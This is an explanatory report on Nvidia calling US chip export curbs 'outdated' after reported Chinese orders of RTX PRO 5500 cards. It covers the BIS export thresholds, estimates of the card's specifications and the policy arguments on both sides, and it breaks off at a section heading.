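# Nvidia's "outdated" criticism of US chip export curbs after the $35 billion Chinese order for RTX PRO 5500 cards

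## What did Nvidia say, and what was it answering?

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that run AI systems. The US government uses export controls to limit which of these processors Nvidia may sell to China. Such controls ban the sale of certain goods to certain countries or require a government license for it. On October 20, 2026, Reuters reported that three of China's largest technology companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards for a total of more than $35 billion. Commenting on the matter, Nvidia called the US restrictions "outdated".

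The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export controls. Washington wants to rein in Chinese technological progress and keep the American lead in AI, according to *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025), a Reuters story published by CP24. The controls set technical limits, and Nvidia makes weaker products for Chinese customers that stay within them. The RTX PRO 5500 complies with the limits, so Nvidia was criticizing the rules while Chinese companies were ordering a product the rules allow.

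### The comment

The only word of Nvidia's comment available to quote is "outdated". It appears in quotation marks in the title of Stan (2026), *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, which covered the Reuters report for the technology news site The Next Web. Search engines and social media display this title, but the headline above the article itself mentions only the order. "Blames" is the outlet's paraphrase. It suggests that Nvidia held the curbs responsible for something, perhaps the rush for a weaker card, the company's lost sales of stronger ones, or the shortage that Reuters described, but the title doesn't make clear which.

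The title does not identify a speaker either, and it is unclear which outlet received the comment. Stan's article retells the Reuters report and went online the same day, so the comment dates from October 20 at the latest. Nvidia may have given it to Reuters when the agency asked about the orders. That would be ordinary practice, but it is an inference from the timing.

There is no sign that Nvidia confirmed the orders. The figures came from anonymous people, not from the company. Two retellings from the following day include no comment from Nvidia: 권 (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, an article for the South Korean site iNews24, and Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*, from India. Nvidia's criticism of the export curbs as "outdated" does not confirm the reported sale, its quantities or its prices.

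It is also unclear which rules Nvidia was criticizing. It probably meant those that keep its stronger chips out of China, since the RTX PRO 5500 complies with the export controls. But the controls are extensive, and Nvidia didn't specify which part it meant by calling them "outdated".

Nvidia had been less pointed a year earlier. In September 2025, Reuters reported weak Chinese demand for the RTX 6000D, a similar card that Nvidia had cut down to meet US rules. In a reply carried by CP24, a spokesperson did not mention the export controls and said the "market is competitive - we offer the best products we can."

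Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been more specific on other occasions. According to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, Huang has said that the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-center chips, which are processors made to run in large linked clusters, from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. The card that the three companies ordered is a different class of product, so this remark cannot replace the missing text of the October comment.

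### The order

ByteDance owns the video app TikTok. Alibaba runs online marketplaces and a large cloud business, and Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat. All three also build AI models and offer chatbots to the public. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million cards between them, with a collective sticker price of over $35 billion. The price per card, again from two sources, was about $11,400. The multiplication goes as follows:

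3,000,000 cards × $11,400 = $34.2 billion

Three million cards at $11,400 each would total $34.2 billion, a little short of $35 billion. Reaching the reported total takes about 3.07 million cards, which is consistent with "more than" 3 million. Both inputs are rounded, so $35 billion is best read as a rough lower bound.

BNN Bloomberg calls the combined value "potential", while Free Press Journal calls it a total at list prices. Yet Nvidia had no public list price for the card. 凤凰网's *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单* (2026), a user's post on the Chinese news portal Phoenix, describes the $11,400 as a reported pre-order price. According to the same post, Nvidia's product page for the card on October 21 said "coming soon" and had a sign-up for notifications, but showed no price. The final price for the three companies, after any volume discount, is unknown.

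Some coverage treated the order as money already spent. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* said the companies had reportedly "spent" it. Buyers may put down a deposit when they order, but they normally pay most of the price around the time of delivery, and Nvidia had none of these cards to deliver in October 2026. According to Stan, the first samples were due in December and regular shipments no sooner than January 2027. Nvidia had also warned its customers that it might not be able to fill the orders.

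In November, Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) put expected deliveries by early 2027 at about 1 percent of the 6 million cards that Chinese customers as a whole had ordered, or some 60,000 cards worth a little under $700 million at the reported price. Buyers who expect rationing also have a reason to order more than they need, which can inflate the total. 권 sensibly concluded that the orders were unlikely to turn into revenue on the same scale.

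### How good the evidence for the order is

The figures in the Reuters report come from three people, who are anonymous because they were not authorized to speak to the media. Two of them reported the three companies' order, the price and the wider total of more than 6 million cards that Chinese buyers had ordered. All three said that Nvidia had not promised delivery and that the buyers wanted the cards mainly for inference, which means running a trained AI model. Each estimate of how many cards Nvidia could supply came from a single source.

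Reuters described these people only as familiar with the matter. It did not say whether they work for Nvidia, a buyer or a distributor, which matters because a distributor sees requests from many customers, while a buyer knows its own order best. The later articles add little confirmation because they rely on the same three people. Stan noted that The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

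Only one piece of evidence comes from a named source. Tansun Technology, which is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, disclosed on October 13, a week before the Reuters report, that it would buy 20,000 RTX PRO 5500 cards. According to 권, Tansun cautioned that short supply and foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery. A stock-exchange filing is better evidence than an anonymous remark, and this one shows that Chinese companies were ordering the card in bulk, but it does not confirm the 3 million figure. At the price Reuters reported, Tansun's order would come to about $228 million, less than 1 percent of the sum for the three large buyers.

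### What a graphics card does for AI

A graphics card is a circuit board that carries a graphics processing unit (GPU) and its own memory. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires calculating the color of millions of points. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. A computer's main processor has far fewer units and is better at long sequences of varied steps.

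This design happens to suit AI. A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and running the model means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. A GPU can do much of that arithmetic in parallel. GPUs suit this work well enough that developers use even gaming cards for it. Asia Times quotes a commentator who says many Chinese AI developers use the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market.

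AI companies use such processors for two kinds of work. The first is training, which builds the model. The computer feeds the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares its prediction with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. When thousands of chips train one model together, they have to exchange results constantly so that they all use the same weights. Slow connections between the chips therefore slow the whole training process.

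Inference comes after training. The weights stay fixed, a user sends a question, and the model produces an answer piece by piece. Because one user's question does not depend on another's, a company can spread the requests over many separate machines, each with a few cards. Stan points out that inference generally needs less computing power than training. That is true of a single request, but a company whose chatbot has many users needs many chips to answer them, which makes it at least understandable that three companies would order millions of workstation cards.

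The three sources said the buyers plan to use the RTX PRO 5500 "mainly for inference", but the card itself isn't limited to that. The uses Nvidia lists for it include inference, generative AI, graphics and simulation, according to 凤凰网. The developers the Asia Times commentator refers to used their gaming cards for both training and inference.

### Workstation cards, data-center chips and Nvidia's generations

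The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation card, a graphics card for the kind of powerful desktop computer that an engineer or film animator might use. Nvidia's leading AI products are data-center chips, which have faster memory and fast links between chips so that thousands can work as one machine. For inference, where the links matter less, a workstation card can be a workable substitute.

Nvidia also sorts its chips by generation. Hopper is the oldest of the three that matter here, Blackwell followed it, and Rubin is the next platform for large data centers. Two of the sources expected Rubin to take much of Nvidia's manufacturing capacity from 2027. A generation is a common design from which the company derives many products, strong and weak, and US rules can treat those products very differently:

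| Product | Generation | Kind | Position under US export controls, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Hopper | Data-center chip | BIS reviews exports to China case by case, with license conditions |
| B300 | Blackwell | Data-center chip | No sales to China |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Blackwell | Workstation card | Complies with the limits |

A chip's age evidently doesn't determine whether Nvidia may sell it to Chinese customers. The B300 and the RTX PRO 5500 belong to the same generation, but only the RTX PRO 5500 may be sold to them, and the H200, which is older than both, still needs an individual review. Reuters placed the RTX PRO 5500 among the most powerful Nvidia chips still available to Chinese buyers, according to BNN Bloomberg, which largely explains why companies that need chips for data centers would order a card for desktop computers.

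### What had changed since 2025

Large Chinese companies had shown little interest in an earlier card of this kind, the RTX 6000D, which Nvidia brought out in 2025. Analysts had expected large sales. CP24 cites a JPMorgan forecast that Nvidia would produce about 1.5 million of the cards in the second half of that year, and a Morgan Stanley forecast of 2 million in the pipeline. 권 writes that the companies thought the card too expensive for its performance, and Stan adds that they were hoping Washington would soon let them buy something more powerful.

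Washington did little to oblige them, and computing capacity in China stayed scarce. Nvidia has since stopped making the RTX 6000D, and 권 writes that its price inside China has reportedly doubled. The RTX PRO 5500 performs much like it. The big buyers had passed over this level of performance in 2025, but a year later they ordered millions of cards that offered it, mainly because their alternatives had not improved. This somewhat supports the view that the curbs shaped the order. Without the curbs, companies of this size would presumably have bought data-center chips.

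The Chinese government also contributed to the change. Beijing restricts imports of some Nvidia products, so it can block a sale that US rules permit. The commentator in Asia Times was discussing a Chinese ban on the RTX 5090D V2, and took it as a sign that China no longer wanted even the downgraded versions of foreign chips. By late September 2026, reports suggested that Beijing might accept the new card. *China may let Alibaba, ByteDance buy Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500* (Stan, 2026) cited a report by The Information that Beijing had told some companies it planned to approve purchases, though The Next Web had not verified the report. A day later, *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (The News International, 2026) reported that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies how many of the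 cards they planned to buy. Reuters reported the orders about three weeks later.

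## Which US rules applied, and how does the RTX PRO 5500 fit within them?

Beijing's approval would have helped the buyers less if Nvidia had also needed a US license to ship the cards. Whether it needs one depends on numerical limits that the US government introduced between October 2022 and January 2026. Most are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of goods that require a license for certain destinations. If a chip fits the entry's description, the exporter generally needs a license to ship it to China. BIS reviews applications under a published policy. For the strongest chips, that policy has been a "presumption of denial", which means that BIS will refuse the license unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

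### October 2022: computing power and connection speed

BIS issued its first limits on AI chips on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a license for China if it both scored 4,800 or more on a measure of computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits used to write each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and AI developers often accept the loss of precision, so manufacturers usually advertise a separate speed for each length. Multiplying by the bit length puts these speeds on a common scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

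BIS seems to have chosen the numbers with Nvidia's A100, a 2020 data-center chip, in mind. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its connections run at exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same computing power but connections of only 400 GB/s. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so the A800 needed no license. Nvidia later did the same with the H800, a Hopper chip.

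### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

BIS closed that gap in a revision that it announced on October 17, 2023 and that took effect a month later. The revision dropped the condition about connection speed, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself. It also gave the score a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

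MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the basic step in running an AI model. Manufacturers count this as two operations on their data sheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, anyone can get the same result by multiplying the TOPS figure on a data sheet by the bit length.

Under the rule's technical notes, if a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts, and the speed used must be the one for "dense" calculations. Nvidia's recent chips can skip some of the zeros in a model, a technique called sparsity, and the company often advertises the speed with sparsity, which is typically twice the dense speed. Using that speed in the formula would typically give a TPP twice the correct value.

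The revision also introduced performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, in effect those from modern manufacturing processes, count toward the area. BIS added the performance density measure because buyers could otherwise get around the TPP limit by linking many small, efficient chips. For example, Nvidia's L4, a small data-center chip, has a TPP of only about 1,936, but its die measures about 294 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 6.6.

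Entry 3A090 has an upper and a lower tier. A data-center chip falls in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. The L4 meets the second condition. The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Lower-tier chips have a lighter procedure, an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter notifies BIS at least 25 days before shipment, and BIS either allows the shipment or requires a license.

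The rules are much more generous to other chips. A note to the entry exempts products that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800, regardless of performance density. If such a product has a TPP of 4,800 or more, the exporter may still try the 25-day notification. The note was meant mainly for gaming cards, and the RTX PRO 5500 depends on it more than on any other part of the rules.

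Nvidia designed its next data-center chip for China, the H20, around the revised limits. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Dividing that by its die area of about 814 square millimeters gives a density of 2.9, under 3.2. The H20 therefore fell outside both tiers.

### April 2025: memory bandwidth

The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had very fast memory, which it could read or write at about 4,000 GB/s. This speed, called memory bandwidth, matters a great deal for inference because the chip has to reread the model's weights for each piece of an answer, and its arithmetic units often sit idle while they wait. A chip that was weak by the 2023 measures could therefore still answer chatbot requests well.

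On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to ship the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government notified Nvidia directly, as export law allows, rather than amending entry 3A090, so the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, doesn't give the exact limit.

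The usual figure of 1,400 GB/s comes from press reports. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Intel had told Chinese customers its chips would need a license if they had at least 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s of the two combined. Reuters later gave the same memory limit in its reporting on Nvidia. Intel and Nvidia evidently worked to the same number, so it is probably right, but it is less certain than the TPP limits.

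### January 2026: case-by-case review

The most recent change before the October comment loosened the rules. In January 2026, after President Donald Trump decided to allow H200 sales, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

Exporters still need a license, which has several conditions. The product must be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. The total computing power of a product shipped to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and the exporter must check who the buyers are and who could use the chips remotely.

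| Date | Limit | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 together with connections of 600 GB/s | License required at or above both |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, with lower TPP limits for dense data-center chips | License required, or in some cases advance notice |
| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth of about 1,400 GB/s, as reported | License required at or above it |
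| January 2026 | TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review for chips below both |

If Nvidia's word "outdated" referred to age, it fits the 4,800 limit best. The limit was four years old in October 2026 and matches an even older chip. In October 2022, it was about 30 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's leading chip, the H100. By October 2026, it was about 9 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, although part of that drop comes from the B300's ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 lacks.

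"Outdated" fits the other limits less well. The memory limit was eighteen months old and the H200 policy only nine. Another rule, on Chinese customers' remote use of chips, came out only in November (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*), so Nvidia cannot have been criticizing that rule's final text.

### The card's memory: 1,398 GB/s

Nvidia introduced the RTX PRO 5500 in September 2026 without a press release. Its product page listed 84 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, according to *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026). That bandwidth is 2 GB/s, or about 0.14 percent, below the reported limit.

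This closeness is hard to explain as a coincidence. The bandwidth of a graphics card follows from two quantities:

Bandwidth = bus width in bits × data rate per line ÷ 8

The bus is the set of parallel lines between the processor and the memory. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has a 512-bit bus, and each line carries 28 gigabits per second. Multiplying these figures and dividing by 8 to convert bits to bytes gives a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s.

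The RTX PRO 5500 has a narrower bus, but sources differ on its width. Nvidia's page did not give one. PNY, which makes and sells Nvidia cards, listed 416 bits, as did ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026). Lilly suspected PNY had made a typo and thought 448 bits was possible. The memory layout supports the larger number. The card has 28 memory modules of 3 gigabytes each, split between the two sides of the board, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. In such a layout, two modules normally share 32 lines, so 28 modules would need 448.

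At the RTX 5090's data rate, a 416-bit bus would reach 1,456 GB/s and a 448-bit bus 1,568 GB/s, both above the 1,400 GB/s export limit. To reach only 1,398 GB/s, Nvidia had to run the memory more slowly than in the RTX 5090, at about 26.9 gigabits per second per line with the narrower bus or 25.0 with the wider one. This reduced speed suggests that Nvidia was aiming to stay under the limit. A narrower bus alone would be weaker evidence, because it could also be a way to save money or to separate the card from more expensive models.

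In 2025, Reuters reported that the RTX 6000D, Nvidia's earlier card for China, had 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The RTX PRO 5500 has the same bandwidth, so Nvidia apparently reused a memory design that had already proved acceptable. The RTX 6000D was exclusive to China, but an American reseller has listed the RTX PRO 5500, so customers elsewhere also get the slower memory.

The card should also pass the reported limit of 1,700 GB/s on combined bandwidth. It connects to the computer through a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 slot, according to ServerNews. That slot carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, or 128 GB/s in all. Adding the memory bandwidth gives 1,526 GB/s.

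### The card's TPP

The computing limit is harder to check because the available specifications of the RTX PRO 5500 give the number of arithmetic units, the memory and the power consumption, but not the "AI TOPS" figure that the formula needs. Nvidia advertises this figure for many of its cards, and for Blackwell cards it is the speed of 4-bit operations with sparsity. Without it, the TPP of the RTX PRO 5500 can only be estimated from related cards.

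The RTX 5090 is the closest relative. Both cards use a die called GB202, which has 192 blocks of arithmetic units known as streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Nvidia switches on 170 of them in each card. TechRadar notes that this also gives both cards the same number of tensor cores, 680, and these are the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Nvidia advertises 3,352 AI TOPS for the RTX 5090, so the calculation is:

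3,352 ÷ 2 = 1,676 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second

1,676 × 4 = 6,704 TPP

If the RTX PRO 5500 ran as fast as the RTX 5090, its TPP would be about 6,700, roughly 40 percent over the limit of 4,800.

A second estimate starts from the RTX PRO 5000, a smaller workstation card with the same die. It has 110 active SMs, and Nvidia lists it at 2,064 AI TOPS, or about 18.8 per SM. At that rate, 170 SMs would give about 3,190 AI TOPS, which corresponds to a TPP of about 6,380. The two estimates are close, and both are well above 4,800.

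This seems to conflict with the reports that the card complies. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* also expected performance comparable to the gaming card's, but based this on the number of cores, not a test. Nvidia can lower a card's speed in AI calculations without removing cores, as it did with the RTX 5090D, released for the Chinese market in January 2025. That card has the same 21,760 general-purpose cores as the RTX 5090 but only 2,375 AI TOPS. By the same calculation, its TPP is 4,750, just under the limit.

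Nvidia has probably capped the RTX PRO 5500 in a similar way. A cap would have to cut its speed by at least 25 to 28 percent, depending on which estimate is closer. The RTX 6000D supports this reading, because Nvidia made it specifically to meet the US rules, yet its 156 active SMs would give it a TPP of about 5,900 to 6,200 without a cap. Core counts are evidently a poor guide to the TPP of Nvidia's cards for China.

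The other possibility is that the card's TPP exceeds 4,800 and Nvidia relies on the 25-day notification, which the rules allow for products not meant for data centers. But BIS can respond to a notification by requiring a license, which would make this route risky for a product with millions of orders. Nvidia did not use it for the RTX 4090, its previous top gaming card, which had a TPP of about 5,285. Instead, it withdrew the card from China and released a slower version.

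An AI TOPS figure from Nvidia would settle most of this question. The limit, a TPP of 4,800, corresponds to 2,400 AI TOPS, so a lower figure on the data sheet would show that the card is under it.

### A workstation card in a data center

Even with a cap, the card would need a license if it counted as a data-center product. The GB202 die measures about 750 square millimeters, so a card with a TPP just below 4,800 would have a performance density of about 6.4. That exceeds 5.92, which would put the card in the upper tier of entry 3A090. To stay out of both tiers, a data-center card with this die would need a TPP below 2,400. Nvidia can therefore sell China twice as much computing power per card without a license if the card is for workstations.

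That label is open to question. Nvidia calls the product a "Workstation Edition", and it has four display outputs, which a data center chip does not need. But ServerNews and TechRadar both describe it as a card for rack-mounted workstations, which fit into the same kind of frame as servers. An owner can also divide the card into two halves with 42 gigabytes of memory each, which is useful when several people share a machine. The three Chinese companies reportedly ordered it in numbers that only data centers could handle.

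The exemption depends on how the manufacturer designs and markets a product. Its wording does not mention how the buyer uses the product, so on a plain reading, workstation cards remain exempt even if a Chinese company fills a data center with them. BIS could take a stricter view of a card that sells mainly to cloud companies, but there is no sign that it had done so by October 20, 2026. If it did, Nvidia could still apply for a license to sell the card. BIS would review applications case by case, as it does for the much stronger H200, because the card's TPP and bandwidth are far below the ceilings of the January 2026 policy.

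The October 2022 rules also restrict exports by end use, requiring a license for many ordinary chips and computers if the exporter knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, or 100 quadrillion 64-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). An RTX 5090 performs about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second. If the RTX PRO 5500 is similar, some 1,900 of them in one hall could reach the threshold. Much would depend on whether BIS regards rows of servers that answer separate requests as a single system. Nvidia would also have to know about the plan, which it might not if it ships through distributors.

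### Why the B300, the H200 and this card are treated differently

The figures show how far apart the five chips are. The RTX PRO 5500 and RTX 6000D figures are estimates that assume no cap, so the true values are probably lower.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5500 | About 6,400 to 6,700 if uncapped | 1,398 GB/s | Reported as compliant |
| RTX 6000D | About 5,900 to 6,200 if uncapped | 1,398 GB/s | Made to comply, now discontinued |
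| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,792 GB/s | Over both the TPP and the memory limit |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | License, case-by-case review |
| B300 | About 54,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No sales |

The H200 performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the level above which a license is required. That TPP is below the January 2026 policy's ceiling of 21,000, and the card's memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s is below the ceiling of 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia can therefore apply to sell it and has some chance of approval.

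The B300 exceeds both ceilings. It performs about 13,500 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. Even at its slower 8-bit speed, its TPP would be about 36,000. The presumption of denial therefore still applies. Nvidia could apply, but BIS would almost certainly refuse.

The RTX 5090 exceeds the TPP limit by 40 percent and the memory limit by 28 percent, even though it is a gaming card sold in ordinary American shops. Nvidia made two weaker versions for China. The first, the RTX 5090D of January 2025, had less computing power but kept the full memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s. After the April 2025 requirement introduced the memory limit, Nvidia released the RTX 5090D V2, which also has slower memory, at 1,344 GB/s.

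Nvidia has repeatedly built products that come within a percent or two of a limit. The H20 had 98.7 percent of the permitted TPP for a chip of its kind, the RTX 5090D had 99 percent, and the RTX PRO 5500 has 99.9 percent of the reported memory limit. This is legal, and to be expected from a company that wants to sell the best product it can. Because Nvidia builds so close to the limits, they largely determine what Chinese customers can buy, including the speed of the memory.

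### Whose word the card's legal status rests on

Neither BIS nor Nvidia appears to have publicly confirmed that the RTX PRO 5500 may be exported to China without a license. The claim comes from press reports. Reuters called the card "export-compliant" without attributing the description to Nvidia, an official or its three sources. Stan used the same term, and Tom's Hardware used the slightly stronger "fully compliant", but both were retelling the Reuters report.

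The indirect evidence is better. The card's bandwidth fits the reported limit almost exactly, and the similar RTX 6000D had already gone on sale in China. Nvidia also risks heavy penalties for shipping a controlled product without a license, so its lawyers will have classified the card before the company let customers order it in such numbers. The card therefore probably complies, and the main gap in the public evidence is its TPP.

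## What does Nvidia argue the curbs get wrong, and what do their defenders answer?

Nvidia can build a card that stays just inside the limits and still think the limits are wrong. Its complaint that they are "outdated" could mean that the numbers in the rules are out of date because chips have improved. It could also mean that the rules rest on an assumption that no longer holds, that Chinese companies have nowhere else to get good AI chips. Or Nvidia may think Washington should not try to slow Chinese AI by withholding chips at all.

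### What "outdated" could mean

"Outdated" suits old numbers or an expired assumption better than an aim that was wrong from the start. Nvidia has used harsher words when it objected to a rule in principle. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion rule, which would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called it "misguided" and said it would cover technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. Nvidia had been milder in early December, when, as Fortune (2025) recalled, Huang held back from criticizing new controls on chipmaking equipment and said only that "interactions with the administration have been great". By May 2025, he was telling reporters in Taipei that the controls on China had been a failure.

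"Outdated" is milder than "misguided" and "failure", so the October comment supports the complaint that the rules have fallen behind events. It is unclear from the comment whether Nvidia meant events in chip design or in Chinese industry, and the company has argued both.

Nvidia's clearest statement about limits becoming outdated came six weeks after the comment, in a press release of November 30, 2026. The company expressed confidence that Congress and the administration would decide which chips may go to "countries of concern" and in what quantities, and would adapt those limits "as technology advances". Nvidia had reason to sound cooperative, since Huang was about to face three congressional sessions on how its chips had reached China (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress*, 2026).

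Nvidia had earlier argued that the curbs rested on an outdated assumption. On a call with investors on May 28, 2025, Huang said that US policy assumed China could not make AI chips, and that this assumption had always been questionable and was now clearly wrong.

Nvidia objects mostly to how the curbs pursue an American lead, and does not openly reject that aim. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, accepts that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. But it also says the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. A rule that keeps Nvidia's best chips out of a market as large as China works against that.

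Whether a limit that stays at its 2022 level is outdated depends on its purpose. In a September 2022 speech, three weeks before BIS issued the first AI chip limits, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said Washington had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A fixed limit is out of date if the goal is a two-generation lead, because the limit should then rise as chips improve. But it serves the goal of the largest possible lead, because the gap between what American and Chinese companies can buy widens every year without any new rule.

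Software complicates the matter further. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months. Over the four years from October 2022 to October 2026, that rate would mean six halvings:

2⁶ = 64

A chip at the 2022 limit could then do work that would have taken 64 such chips when BIS set the limit. At the slow end of the researchers' range, a halving every 14 months, the factor is about 11. Their data stop before 2024, so this is an extrapolation. Still, the limit is now further below the best hardware, and a buyer can do more with a chip at that limit. Nvidia can fairly call the limit "outdated" because hardware has improved, and its critics can fairly do so because the same chip can now do more.

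### The national-security case for the curbs

When BIS introduced the limits, it said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military planning and decisions, and commit human rights abuses. Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", civilian companies and universities are also expected to share useful technology with the armed forces, so US officials have been unwilling to treat a sale to a Chinese internet company as purely commercial.

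Washington chose to restrict chips because they are the easiest part of AI to control. They are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone can copy, and researchers publish many of the ideas behind it. Defenders of the curbs argue that advanced AI helps armies and intelligence services, that it takes a great deal of computing power to build and run, and that China cannot make enough of the necessary chips. So each sale Washington blocks should leave China with less AI than it would otherwise have.

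Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued in 2025 that Chinese models could come close to the best American ones while the United States kept a large advantage in total computing power. Computing power determines how many people a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, so defenders of the curbs do not need to show that Chinese companies are unable to build good models. A strong model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab known for getting good results from limited hardware, is therefore weaker evidence against the curbs than it seems.

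Nvidia disputes the claims about Chinese supply and military use. It also argues that the curbs cost the United States research money and drive developers to its rivals.

### "China has its own chips"

Huang's remark to investors in May 2025 has some technical support. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that year that the Ascend 910C, a data-center chip from China's Huawei, performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has 3,200 GB/s of memory bandwidth. That is a TPP of nearly 12,500 under the US formula. Huawei's chip thus has more than twice the memory bandwidth of the RTX PRO 5500 and about 2.6 times the TPP that Nvidia may sell without a license or notification. If one compares only single chips, a rule that bars Nvidia from selling Chinese companies a chip as good as one Huawei already makes looks outdated.

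The strongest reply is that Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make relatively few AI chips that year. Chris McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former National Security Council official, argued in December 2025 that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia in both quality and volume. If they are right, a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia often gets no chip at all, however good Huawei's best product is.

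Chinese buyers' behavior also weakens Nvidia's premise. Reuters, in the story carried by BNN Bloomberg, took the RTX PRO 5500 orders as a sign of continuing demand for Nvidia hardware. Companies with plentiful alternatives would be unlikely to order millions of workstation cards for data centers. Some buyers also pay high prices for hardware they cannot legally import. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that black-market prices for racks of B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million.

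Even the poor reception of the RTX 6000D in 2025 is ambiguous evidence that Chinese companies prefer Chinese chips. ChannelNews' *Nvidia's Compliant Chip Blacklisted in Technology Sovereignty Push* reported that engineers at large Chinese companies found its early test results unimpressive and said they could easily get older Nvidia RTX products instead, including some that the export rules cover. ChannelNews also reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were using more Chinese chips, but to fill gaps that US restrictions had left.

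Nvidia answers that China will close the gap. In September 2025, Huang said on a podcast that China was "nanoseconds behind" and described its engineers as hungry and fast-moving. On this view, today's shortage of Chinese chips is a reason to compete now, before Huawei can fill the orders. This forecast differs from Huang's claim to investors that China already has what it needs. The October order supports neither, because it shows only that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products.

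### Lost sales and research money

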